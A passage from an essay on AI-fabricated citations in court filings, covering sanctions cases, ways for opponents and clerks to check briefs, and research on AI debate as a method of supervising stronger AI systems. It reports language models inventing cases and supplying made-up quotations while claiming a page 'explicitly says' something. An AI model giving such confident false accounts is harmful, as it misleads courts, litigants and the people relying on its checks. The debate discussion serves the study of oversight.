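A rule that requires checking does little if judges enforce it only against invented cases. In April 2026, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein of the federal court in Manhattan fined the lawyer Tricia Lindsay $2,500 over two briefs in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, he first said he would not count wrong page or volume numbers for real, supportive cases, wrong case names in otherwise correct citations, or real cases on the right subject whose holdings Lindsay had "completely mischaracterized".

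He counted a case only if nobody could find it by name, or if it was not where Lindsay said it was and had nothing to do with her point. If she had filed the invented paragraph about the deposit, he would have counted *Brandt* but probably not *Lowe*, because *Lowe* concerns deposits.

Gorenstein called a citation that mischaracterises a holding "grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions". He still set the mischaracterised holdings aside, probably because he had started the sanctions process himself and needed to show bad faith. Citing a case that does not exist is strong evidence that the lawyer never looked it up, while a wrong account of a real case could be an honest misreading. Mischaracterised holdings are therefore harder to punish than invented cases, and they also take more reading to find.

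The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight instances in one motion where the cited authority did not support the stated point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or did not contain the quoted words. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026), Judge Wang found in *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue* that a self-represented litigant had described one holding as the opposite of what the court decided.

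Before it wrote its new rule, the Tenth Circuit had also required lawyers to check more than whether their cases exist. In a case reported by Colorado Politics (2026), it ordered a lawyer named Amarsingh to pay $1,000 because she had not confirmed that her cases "exist and stand for the propositions" she cited them for. Weeks later, it warned another lawyer that real cases must "arguably stand for" the propositions they are cited for, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026). The word "arguably" protects a lawyer who reads *Harlow* in a contestable way, as lawyers must often do for their clients, but a careless lawyer could also use it to defend a bad reading.

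None of this covers the reasoning that connects the authorities. Suppose the tenant's lawyer corrects all four citation errors in the invented paragraph by removing *Brandt*, *Lowe* and *Nairn*, along with the claims that depended on them, and quoting *Harlow* accurately. She can now truthfully sign Florida's statement and the first three parts of the Tenth Circuit's. But her brief still omits *Reyes v. Lunt* and the 60-day limit in section 12(2), and it still treats the landlord's silence as proof that the flat was undamaged.

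Professional ethics rules only partly cover the omission of *Reyes*. American conduct rules generally require lawyers to disclose controlling decisions directly against them if the opponent has not, but only decisions they know about. A lawyer who leaves all the research to a language model may never learn that *Reyes* exists. Rule 11 is better suited because it requires a reasonable inquiry, which should have turned up the case. But the judge has to know about *Reyes* to see that the lawyer missed it.

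Courts could not easily solve the rest of the problem by requiring lawyers to certify that their reasoning is sound. Anyone can show that a statement about *Brandt* is false by searching for the case, but the main evidence that a lawyer's reasoning was unsound would usually be that the judge disagreed with it. Punishing lawyers for that would discourage the new or unpopular arguments that Rule 11 deliberately allows.

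### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

The *Flycatcher* case shows how far a judge can go under the existing rules, and how little those rules may affect a lawyer who ignores them. The toy company Flycatcher sued Affable Avenue and many other businesses for trademark infringement and unfair competition, among other claims. On 20 June 2025, Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, asked the court to dismiss the case.

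Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of false citations in his brief. Feldman replied that he had lost access to some research databases, and asked MacMull to check the corrected version for him. He then claimed he had already told the court about the problem. He had not, so MacMull told the judge himself on 26 June.

Failla ordered Feldman to show cause. He answered a day late, writing that scribes in the "ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal" had carried the stylus as a "sacred trust", and that he had failed in that trust. Three days later he filed a letter whose first paragraph was a single, broken sentence nine lines long. The contrast led Failla to examine both documents more closely. She found that Feldman's answer quoted an article on a law firm's website but attributed the words to the *Mata* decision. She warned him that knowing how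 to verify a case was part of his job, whatever technology he used.

On 8 August, two weeks before his hearing, Feldman filed a proposed reply brief that cited two more nonexistent decisions, both under the name *Himmelstein*. Their reference numbers belonged to a criminal appeal and a dispute over a rule about pet shops. The real *Himmelstein* decision he needed was on the pages of Flycatcher's brief that his reply cited.

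Feldman testified under oath at the hearing that he had found cases through online searches, put the first brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, and never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases in that brief, 14 did not exist. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he "didn't have the time".

On 5 February 2026, Failla struck out Affable's motion and entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. Before ending a case this way, judges in her circuit weigh whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, harmed others, showed a pattern of misconduct, corrected it, and is likely to repeat it. All five factors counted against Feldman, and Failla stressed the pattern. She did not need to find that he knew each case was fake, because he knew his method was likely to produce false citations and had avoided checking.

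In October Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work on the false citations, according to The National Law Review (2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practised alone and had limited means.

Rule 11 gave Failla the power to punish Feldman, but it did not make him verify anything. He filed false citations three times, twice after she had warned him, and each time someone else found them. The largest penalty, a default judgment, also fell on his client, Affable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would presumably be a malpractice suit against him. The court also did not decide whether Affable's legal arguments were any good. In a separate opinion that day, Failla ruled on a motion to dismiss by two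 other defendants. Affable may have had a winning point among its 46 real cases, but the sanction made that irrelevant.

### Whether the rules change what people file

Critics of disclosure and certification rules point to the number of filings with AI hallucinations. American courts and opposing lawyers have caught more than 1,500 in three years, over 650 of them in 2026, according to an article in The National Law Review. The article concludes that disclosure requirements of every kind are failing. It adds that certification gives lawyers no new reason to check their citations, because recklessly filing unverified ones already violates Rule 11.

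The numbers are weak support for the first claim. They count only errors that somebody caught, and people are looking harder than they did in 2023 because judges know what to look for and opposing lawyers can recover their costs. The fall in Charlotin's worldwide count during 2026 doesn't show that the rules work either, although Henderson reports that Charlotin attributes it partly to greater awareness.

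Comparing courts would be more informative. Before June 2026, several of Florida's judicial circuits had disclosure and certification orders and others did not. Researchers could check every citation in a random sample of briefs from each group, filed before and after the orders began, and compare the error rates. No one appears to have published such a study, so there is no good estimate of how many errors any of these rules prevents.

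The critics' claim that certification adds nothing to Rule 11 is stronger for some filers than for others. Lindsay's case supports it. When Gorenstein asked how the fake cases had got into her briefs, she stated that she manually compares citations with the primary sources and verifies that they support her points. He found it obvious that she had not done so, and a certificate would only have added another false statement. Feldman filed fake cases again after a personal warning from a judge, which is more forceful than any form.

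But sanctions cases include only lawyers whom the rules failed to stop. A lawyer who read the Tenth Circuit's list, opened *Lowe* and deleted the citation would not appear in any database. The list may help her because it is concrete. The phrase "a human independently verified" makes clear that asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is not enough, while "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" leaves that open. The National Law Review makes this argument for the Tenth Circuit's rule and concedes that the rule's effect is unproven.

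New rules can also add penalties. The Tenth Circuit will be able to treat the affected issue as waived, so the party loses that argument, and it can sanction the signer, the client or both. A lawyer who isn't deterred by a $1,000 fine may take more care if her client could lose an issue on appeal. Florida's unqualified statement may be easier to enforce, because a judge can show it is false without proving what the lawyer knew.

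An article in the National Law Review proposes a check that depends less on filers' honesty. Filers would attach a copy of every case they cite, and the court's filing system would reject any citation without one. According to the article, a hallucinated case could never pass because it has no text. But the lawyers in *Mata* submitted copies of fake opinions that ChatGPT had written, so the system would also have to compare each copy with an official or independent source.

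With that change, the proposal could remove most invented cases before a judge sees them. *Lowe* is real, so the proposal would not reject it, but it would give the judge and the opponent the full text, so either could check the case without having to find it.

### Filers without lawyers

Self-represented people file many of the fabricated citations that courts catch, and most of the new rules apply to them. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2025) ruled against a self-represented man and added that it would also dismiss his appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. In *Miller*, Judge Wang wrote that a self-represented litigant must still ensure that an authority "stands for the proposition" he cites it for. She struck the litigant's objections and ordered him to show why she should not sanction him.

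Courts can fairly expect a tenant without a lawyer to look up *Brandt*, but it is less reasonable to make her certify that *Lowe* supports her point, because she may read all of it and not understand what the judges decided. A rule that requires this could lead her to sign something she cannot assess, or to drop a good argument for fear of the penalty. Unlike Affable, she has no lawyer to sue for the loss.

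Exempting the tenant would be unfair to the landlord, who would have to pay someone to answer arguments based on cases that do not exist. Courts can instead adjust what happens after a first mistake. The National Law Review recommends plain-language examples and a chance to correct minor errors. *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025), an order from the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, which hears bankruptcy appeals in the same region, already offers a similar chance. If a filing is inaccurate because of apparent AI use, the court strikes it and gives the party 14 days to file a corrected one, but it can still impose sanctions. Fourteen days is enough time for the tenant to remove *Brandt*, but she may still need a lawyer's help to find out what is wrong with *Lowe*.

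## The opposing party as a check

A judge can punish a false certificate only after somebody finds the error. In *Flycatcher*, a lawyer for another defendant found it. In most disputes, the opposing party has the best reason to look for such errors.

### Why an objection is easier to check than an argument

The landlord in the deposit case loses money if the tenant's argument succeeds, so his lawyer has a reason to read *Lowe v. Carver* to the end. The lawyer also knows things the judge does not. His client can tell him that the tenant left no forwarding address, and if he handles deposit disputes every month, he has probably come across *Reyes v. Lunt*.

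This helps the judge because confirming an objection usually takes much less work than finding the flaw. Without the landlord's lawyer, the judge could find *Reyes* only through a new search, but once the lawyer names the case, the judge has just one decision to read. The 60-day limit is even quicker to check, since the lawyer can cite section 12(2) and the page of evidence about the address. The judge can confirm both points without trusting the lawyer.

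An objection that *Lowe* does not support the tenant's point takes longer to confirm, because the judge would have to read the whole decision. But the tenant's lawyer could defeat the objection in a reply by citing a page that supports her point. If she cites none, the judge has good reason to think there is no such page. Being able to reply also protects her against a bad objection. If the landlord's lawyer cites an invented case as overruling *Harlow v. Pike*, the tenant's lawyer has a strong reason to look it up.

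On the wardrobe, the exchange can show the judge which facts and cases matter, but it cannot settle the question.

### What the opponent needs

This check works only if there is an opposing party and that party can recognise errors in the reasoning. A landlord without a lawyer may not be able to.

He also needs time and money. If the deposit is $2,000, nobody will pay a lawyer to spend two days reading forty cases.

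The opposing lawyer must also not have made the same mistake. Suppose both lawyers ask the same language model about late deposits, and both answers include the penalty in *Nairn v. Stott*, which a higher court has overruled. The lawyers will argue about whether the landlord missed the deadline, and neither will tell the judge that the penalty no longer exists.

Even a capable opponent looks only for errors that hurt his side. If the landlord accepts that the limit is normally 30 days, his lawyer has little reason to check the citation for it. An invented case cited for a correct and undisputed rule can therefore go unnoticed by both lawyers. The invented case may not change the result, but the judge could still copy it into the ruling.

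### *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*

In January 2025 an Illinois jury awarded $24 million for two children who suffered permanent brain damage from lead paint in their apartment. The Chicago Housing Authority, which owned the apartment, asked the judge to set the verdict aside. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) describes the history of that motion and the errors in it.

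At trial, the judge had barred the Authority from suggesting other sources of lead unless an expert connected them to the children. The Authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, argued in its motion that this was a mistake and cited *Mack v. Anderson*, in which the state's Supreme Court had supposedly allowed such evidence. On 20 May the plaintiffs' lawyers responded that, as far as they could tell, the case "does not exist". The firm admitted this in June and blamed a partner who had used ChatGPT. At a hearing on 17 July, Larry Mason, the lead lawyer who had signed the motion, said three times that the problem was limited to one case.

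Five days later the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a motion for sanctions that listed 14 places where the Authority had cited cases that did not support its claims. For example, the Authority had claimed in its motion that the Illinois Supreme Court approved a remittitur, a judge's reduction of a jury's award, in *Barry v. Owens-Corning*. The court actually wrote, "We will not vacate the award or order a remittitur." Judge Thomas Cushing could confirm that error by reading one sentence. The plaintiffs also found false quotations and wrong citations in two earlier filings, one of which cited a second invented case.

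Cushing wrote that without the work of the plaintiffs' lawyer, "none of this would have come to light". He struck two sections of the Authority's motion and ordered Mason and the firm to pay a total of $59,500 for 59.5 hours of that lawyer's time at $1,000 an hour.

The check worked, but it took two rounds. With $24 million at stake, the plaintiffs used their first response to expose *Mack*, a case ChatGPT had invented, which is the easiest kind of error to find. According to the order, their later motion exposed the 14 misdescribed authorities. The plaintiffs' lawyers began looking more closely after the July hearing, according to the passage of their motion quoted in Above the Law's *Biglaw AI Apocalypse Brews As One Fake Case Turns Into Litany* (2025). *Mack* had given them a reason to distrust everything else, and without it they might never have looked so closely.

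Goldberg Segalla attributed only the two invented cases to AI, so nobody has established that a language model wrote the 14 misdescriptions. The plaintiffs could check those descriptions without knowing who or what wrote them.

### When neither side notices

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides cited cases that did not exist. The city's lead lawyer had used an AI research tool and filed four invented citations in two documents. The plaintiff's lead lawyer had used a drafting program called First Drafts and filed two invented citations in a brief opposing the city's motion. Both lead lawyers were from other states, and each had a local colleague whose signature also appeared on the filings. Neither local lawyer had checked the citations.

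When her court could not find cases that both sides had cited, Judge Sharion Aycock discovered that the cases were invented. All four lawyers first learned from her order of 10 December 2025 that their own filings contained invented cases, so neither side had warned the other. In June 2026, having already cancelled the trial, she removed all four from the case and fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each.

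The two sides had cited different invented cases, and a simple search by either would have exposed the other's. But lawyers on both sides had a habit of not checking cases, so neither side caught the other's fake citations. The city's lawyer also insisted that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake, but Aycock gave her no credit for that. If she was right, her opponent may have had little to dispute and so less reason to look up the cases.

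In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an employment case, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated. The plaintiff's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had used AI tools to draft his briefs. One fabricated quotation, about repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), was attributed to *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real decision that never mentions summary judgment. The opinion says that the defendants "did not alert the court" to the fabrications and appear to have learned of them only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain himself.

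The defendants won even though they did not notice that Mostafavi's quotations were false. He had argued that the trial judge had no power to consider a second motion for summary judgment, but a California Supreme Court decision, *Le Francois v. Goel*, directly contradicted him, and the defendants answered his arguments on their merits. An opponent can defeat a wrong conclusion without checking every citation behind it, and a busy lawyer may see no need to do more. The appeal judges then had to do the checking, and complained of the "excessive time" it took to track down the authorities and research the issues themselves.

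### Whether opponents should have to look

The court fined Mostafavi $10,000 but awarded nothing to the defendants' lawyers, partly because they had not reported the fabrications. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) takes this as a hint that courts may come to expect lawyers to catch an opponent's fake citations. The hint is weak, because the judges also cited the defendants' failure to submit a statement of the fees they had requested, which LawNext does not discuss.

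The ABA Journal, citing April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these decisions, reports that later courts have used "stronger language" on the subject. Some courts have also recognised the burden of answering a false brief. Mealey's *Oregon Panel Awards $8,044 In Attorney Fees For Responding To Fake Cites* (2026) reports that an Oregon appeals panel awarded more than $8,000 in fees for responding to a brief with six fake citations. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), a court found that having to answer fabricated authority had harmed the other party and struck out the brief.

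Opponents can usually find these errors with less work than judges can, which is the main argument for expecting them to look. But a duty to look would make the innocent side pay to audit the other side's work, and it would be hardest on people who can barely afford a lawyer. Paying opponents for errors they report has fewer drawbacks, but payment can be slow and isn't guaranteed. The lawyer in *Jordan* worked for a share of the award, so he went unpaid for his 59.5 hours until Cushing ordered payment more than four months later. A lawyer who suspects a misgrounded citation may not be paid at all, because some judges, like Gorenstein in the *Jimenez-Fogarty* case, disregard mischaracterised holdings when they decide on penalties.

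### Filings nobody opposes

The second invented case in *Jordan*, *First Chicago Bank v. Brandwein*, appeared in the Authority's February 2025 request for more time to prepare the post-trial motion. The plaintiffs didn't want to contest the request, so they didn't study it, and nobody reported the invented case until July. The consequences were small because the Authority was asking only for an extension.

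More can be at stake in other unopposed filings. A defendant may never respond to a lawsuit, or a party may ask for an emergency order before the other side knows about it. The judge then hears only one side, with nobody to point out the flaws in its argument. The same is true when a judge signs an order that one party drafted. When lawyers appear without an opponent, American ethics rules generally require them to disclose important facts, even if those facts hurt their case. That rule would cover the missing forwarding address if the tenant's lawyer knew about it, but it would not help a judge discover that *Reyes* exists.

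An opposing party without a lawyer is a partial check. A landlord who represents himself knows about the forwarding address and can look up an invented case, but he is likely to miss errors that take legal training to find. No study appears to have measured how many of the other side's errors such litigants catch.

When a self-represented person sues a company, the company's lawyers can check the plaintiff's citations, but the plaintiff has no lawyer to check the company's. A judge who relies equally on both parties' objections will therefore learn more about the plaintiff's mistakes than about the company's.

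### AI systems that argue against each other

AI safety researchers face a similar problem, since people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a person. The systems take turns making short statements, and the person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Each system wins only if the other loses, so training should teach each to expose the other's mistakes.

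A mathematical argument supports the proposal. NP is the class of questions whose answer a checker can confirm quickly once somebody supplies a proof. The class PSPACE includes these questions and, most experts believe, much harder ones, such as who can force a win in certain complicated games. A judge could never examine every sequence of moves in such a game. But if one debater claims a winning move, the other gives the best reply, and they continue in this way, the judge has to follow only one sequence to its end. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge who can check only simple steps could settle any PSPACE question if both debaters played perfectly, but only NP questions after hearing a single argument.

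"AI Safety via Debate" reports a first experiment in which the judge was a simple image classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two AI systems competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

For debate to work with people, lies have to be easier to refute than the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that this is a hypothesis about the best possible debaters, and real ones may fall short. The judge can also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two risks in each round. A check may let a false claim through even when the person does it properly, or the person may do it wrongly. In court, the first could happen if a judge confirmed only that *Lowe* exists, and the second if the judge read *Lowe* and misunderstood it.

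Khan and colleagues ran one of the main early tests in 2024. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a long passage that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the passage, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

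Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker models as judges and added subjects such as mathematics and programming. Debate helped much less when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. In that setting, it did not significantly outperform asking the judge model directly, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). If the same is true of people, an opponent helps most when he knows something the judge does not, as the landlord's lawyer does about the forwarding address.

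Both teams also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. Consultancy resembles an unopposed application. Judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two debaters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an earlier finding that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

### Newer tests with human judges

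Two later studies measured what people believed before and after they heard the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the second study, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and each participant judged only one exchange.

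| Correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before one-sided advice | After one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, people became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after one-sided advice. The advice reduced accuracy most, from 63.4% to 55.9%, among people in the COVID-19 study who had started with mainstream beliefs.

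The gain in the newer study is probably less impressive than it looks. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain why the debate group started below 50%. Because each question had two possible answers, the group would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had just confused everyone into guessing. The group that heard one adviser started at 51.3%, so it had less room to improve. The study's 507 participants were split across five experiments, with only about a hundred in each on average. Even after a debate, more than 40% of answers were wrong.

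A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. This is mildly encouraging for appeal courts, where several judges usually decide together, but Carro and colleagues did not use trained judges or legal questions.

Stronger AI systems may also be harder to supervise in this way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who compared supervision methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the system, but every method's success rate fell as the system grew stronger.

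A search turned up very few tests on legal questions. In *Debate-Feedback* (2025), several language models argue about whether the plaintiff or the defendant will win a case, and another model uses their debate to predict the result. No human judge appears to take part. Predicting who wins is also a different task from finding the flaw in a brief.

### How far the tests resemble a court

Courts share some features with the tests in which debate worked best. Much of a legal dispute concerns fixed texts, such as a statute, a contract or an earlier decision, and each side can quote them to the judge. But the software in the test by Khan and colleagues marked genuine quotations automatically, while in *Noland* the opposing side did not notice that 21 quotations were false. A court could have a program compare each quotation with the published opinion. The judge and the opponent could then focus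 on whether *Harlow* supports the tenant.

Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a passage that contained everything they needed to answer the question. The law as a whole is not a fixed text in that sense. In the deposit case, both lawyers could quote section 12(1) and *Harlow* perfectly without mentioning *Reyes*.

The tests also had an answer key, so the researchers could count how often the judges were right. Nobody has an answer key for the wardrobe question, so if a debate changes a judge's mind about it, researchers can record the change but cannot tell whether the decision improved.

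The debaters were also evenly matched, because Carro and colleagues used the same model on both sides. A court may instead hear a large firm against a landlord representing himself, and the better advocate may then win for reasons unrelated to the law. The mixed results in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that the same risk arises when AI systems act as judges.

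These differences make it hard to predict how much an AI debate would help a judge in an ordinary contested case, where two lawyers are already arguing. An unopposed application seems a better place to try one. A court could ask an AI system for the strongest objections to the application, each with a page reference, and a clerk could check them before the judge read any. The judge would gain at least some of what an opponent provides. But the system might miss facts that only the absent party knows, such as the forwarding address, and a judge who saw a few weak objections might wrongly conclude that no better ones existed.

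## Checking a brief inside the court

If the filer and the opponent both miss an error, only the judge and the law clerks can still catch it before the ruling. Courts had to catch such errors before AI too. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, recalls in Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* that lawyers often filed briefs whose citations did not support their arguments, and that a clerk or the opposing lawyer sometimes pointed it out. Slomanson (2026), in *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget*, warns that emerging rules in California push judges to verify authorities more aggressively and may strain courts already short of resources.

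### Seven steps from the citations to the conclusion

A clerk can work through a brief in the order below, which puts most of the quick checks first. The times are rough assumptions for a brief with 40 citations, because the main tests of checking software did not time people.

| Step | Errors it can expose | Time by hand | What software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List each citation, any quoted words and the point it supports | None yet | 30 minutes | Extracts standard citations, may miss unusual ones |
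| 2. Look up each case and compare its name with its reference number | Fabricated cases | 40 minutes | Reliable if the database holds the case |
| 3. Search the decision for each quotation | False quotations | 1 hour | Reliable if the full text is available |
| 4. Read the cited passage against the point | Misgrounded citations | 3 to 13 hours | Flags suspects but misses some |
| 5. Check the later history | Overruled or outdated authority | 1 hour, plus reading | A citator flags the case, and a person reads the later decision |
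| 6. Search the law afresh | Omitted contrary authority | 2 hours or more per issue | Suggests cases, cannot show that none is missing |
| 7. Test each inference | Misapplied rules and conclusions that do not follow | 1 hour or more | No reliable tool |

The first step takes some judgement, because a sentence may make two claims while its citation supports only one. Software handles the rest fairly well, though the GPT-5 system that Liu and colleagues tested left some citations unchecked, typically because their format was unusual.

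ABA Journal's *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations* reports that Judge Carl Barbier found nine made-up citations in a motion from the New Orleans city law department. The lookup in step 2 would have been enough to catch them. But a citation the lookup doesn't find may still be real. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs of 2012 to 2021, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, mostly Westlaw or Lexis references. At that rate, a clerk checking 40 genuine citations would fail to find about four. For those, the clerk can try a paid database or order the filer to supply a copy.

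GPT-5 flagged every nonexistent case in that test and every case whose name did not match its reference. Flagging the nonexistent cases is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues cited them to law report series with made-up names, whereas invented citations in real filings usually imitate a genuine series.

An ordinary program can do step 3 without a language model. It can search *Harlow v. Pike* for "the sole and conclusive test", provided it allows for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes to a quotation. A person then has to decide whether a mismatch matters. The AI systems in the Princeton test found more than ten slips in briefs people wrote before ChatGPT, such as "jurisdiction over all" where the court had written "jurisdiction of all".

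For step 5, the clerk runs each important authority through a citator. This also helps with step 6, because a citator lists later decisions that cite a case. If the judges in *Reyes v. Lunt* discussed *Harlow*, the clerk would find *Reyes* on that list. Otherwise, the clerk would have to search for cases by their facts, such as belongings left behind at the end of a tenancy. No search can prove that nothing is missing, but the clerk can reasonably stop when differently worded searches keep returning the same cases.

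In the last step, the clerk rewrites the argument as numbered claims and checks whether each one could be false even if the earlier claims were true. The inference from the landlord's silence clearly fails this test. The clerk also compares every condition of the rule with the evidence and reads the neighbouring provisions, where they would find the 60-day limit in section 12(2).

*Closing the Loop* (2026) is a research proposal to automate this step. A language model would write the argument in a formal language for law, and a separate program would check it as software checks mathematical proofs. Nothing that failed the check would reach the final output. The court would still have to decide whether a legal rule covers the facts, which is a difficult part of the work. For example, a program could confirm that the tenancy ended on 1 March if handing back the keys ends a tenancy, but somebody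 would have to decide whether that rule covers a tenant who left a wardrobe behind.

### How well software reads for support

Step 4 is the slowest, so a tool that did it reliably would save the most time. Verma (2026) tested 14 configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on citations from American court opinions and briefs in *Is this Citation on Point?*. Each model received a passage containing a citation, along with the text of the cited page (or the whole decision if the citation gave no page), and had to answer whether that text supported the point it was cited for. Verma corrupted some citations by substituting an unrelated case and others by changing only the page number.

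The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, was among the best on briefs, where it caught 82% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 14.4% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 5.4% but missed nearly half of the wrong pages.

The reasons the models gave could mislead a clerk. In one example, a brief quoted a decision about reading statements in context. Verma changed the page number to one where the court described competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation, claimed that the page "explicitly says" something about context, and supplied a quotation that was not there. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with a similar claim. A clerk should use the tool's answer to decide which page to open, and ignore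 its explanation until after reading the page.

Stricter instructions increased both detections and false alarms. When Verma told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic, GPT-5's detection rate on briefs rose from 77% to 91%, and its false alarm rate rose from 14.4% to 22.5%.

Citing the wrong page of the right case is also a milder fault than citing *Lowe v. Carver*, where no page supports the point. Verma does not claim that his corruptions match the errors language models make in real drafts. Some of the corrupted citations may have been acceptable, because three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the expected answers only 84% to 88% of the time. People with litigation experience would probably also disagree about some of the citations in step 4.

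The Princeton test shows how false alarms add up when one system does several steps. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error, and in a brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. About three-quarters of the flags from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, were correct, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. The excerpts were short, with a median of two citations, and GPT-5 still reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of them, so a court would have to give it a long brief in pieces.

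### What courts have in use

There is little public information about citation-checking software inside courts. The closest court project that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson name in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* is a collaboration between Stanford University and Los Angeles County that uses AI to screen default judgments for defects. They do not describe it as a citation checker. A default judgment usually follows when a defendant never responds, so no opponent is there to object. The paper proposes similar screening for citations, at or before filing, so that clerks could spend their time helping people without lawyers.

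Charlotin is testing his own checking tool for lawyers, but he told AFP that he could not guarantee it would make no mistakes, The Straits Times reported. Independent tests of the checkers that courts buy or pilot do not appear to be public. The general-purpose models in the two studies above may do better or worse than a commercial product with a complete database. Liu and colleagues suggest their 1,300 excerpts as a test for public agencies to run before buying a product. A court that ran it would learn how many false quotations the product misses and how many good citations it flags. The court would still need its own examples of overruled and omitted cases, because the excerpts do not test for those.

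### How much a spot check finds

A judge with no such tool, and no 13 hours to spare, may decide to check a few citations chosen at random. Suppose a brief has N citations, k of them are false, and the judge checks n. The chance of finding at least one false citation is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every citation the judge picks is sound.

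Take a brief like Feldman's in *Flycatcher*, with 14 false citations out of 60. The first citation the judge picks is sound with probability 46/60, the second with probability 45/59, and so on. For five citations:

(46/60) × (45/59) × (44/58) × (43/57) × (42/56) ≈ 0.25

The judge therefore has about a 75% chance of finding at least one false citation. If only one of a brief's 58 citations is false, the chance falls to 5/58, or about 9%.

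A small sample is therefore a decent way to catch a filer who checked nothing, but a poor way to clear a brief. The judge would need to check 11 citations to have a 95% chance of catching Feldman, and 56 to have the same chance of finding the single error among 58. If she checks five citations out of 60, she has at least a 95% chance of finding a false one only if 27 or more are false.

The formula also assumes that the judge recognises a false citation whenever she checks one. That is reasonable for an invented case, but she may not notice when a real case does not support the point. If she has a 70% chance of noticing, her chance of finding one such citation among 58 drops from 9% to about 6%.

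A court should therefore do the quick checks for every citation and sample only when reading the authorities themselves. Even then, choosing at random wastes effort if the judge can tell which authorities matter. The deposit case depends mainly on section 12 and *Harlow*, and a judge who reads those two covers more of the argument than one who reads five citations chosen at random. Some random checks are still worth adding, because filers then cannot predict which citations will go unread.

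Imperfect software can also do better than chance at picking which citations to check. Suppose a tool performs on misgrounded citations as GPT-5.4 did on wrong pages in briefs. On the brief with one bad citation among 58, it would wrongly flag about eight good citations and have an 82% chance of flagging the bad one. A clerk who read the nine or so flagged citations would have roughly that chance of finding the error, compared with 16% for nine picked at random. The tool would still miss the error almost one time in five, so the clerk could not treat the unflagged citations as confirmed.

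### The Louisiana order

A judge can also use the first error found in a brief to decide how much more of it to check. Edwards (2026) did this in *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, a personal injury case in which Brooks said he had tripped over a security cable in a Lowe's store. Before the trial, his lawyers asked the judge to keep five kinds of evidence from the jury, including the $1,260,000 that another jury had awarded him in 2021.

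To support that request, they claimed that courts "consistently and uniformly" treat the amounts of earlier verdicts as irrelevant, and cited two decisions. Edwards read both and found nothing in either about earlier settlements or verdicts. The brief also quoted words that did not appear in one of the decisions, and the page it cited for them was about sanctions. Edwards wrote, "This mismatch prompted the Court to question the rest of the cites."

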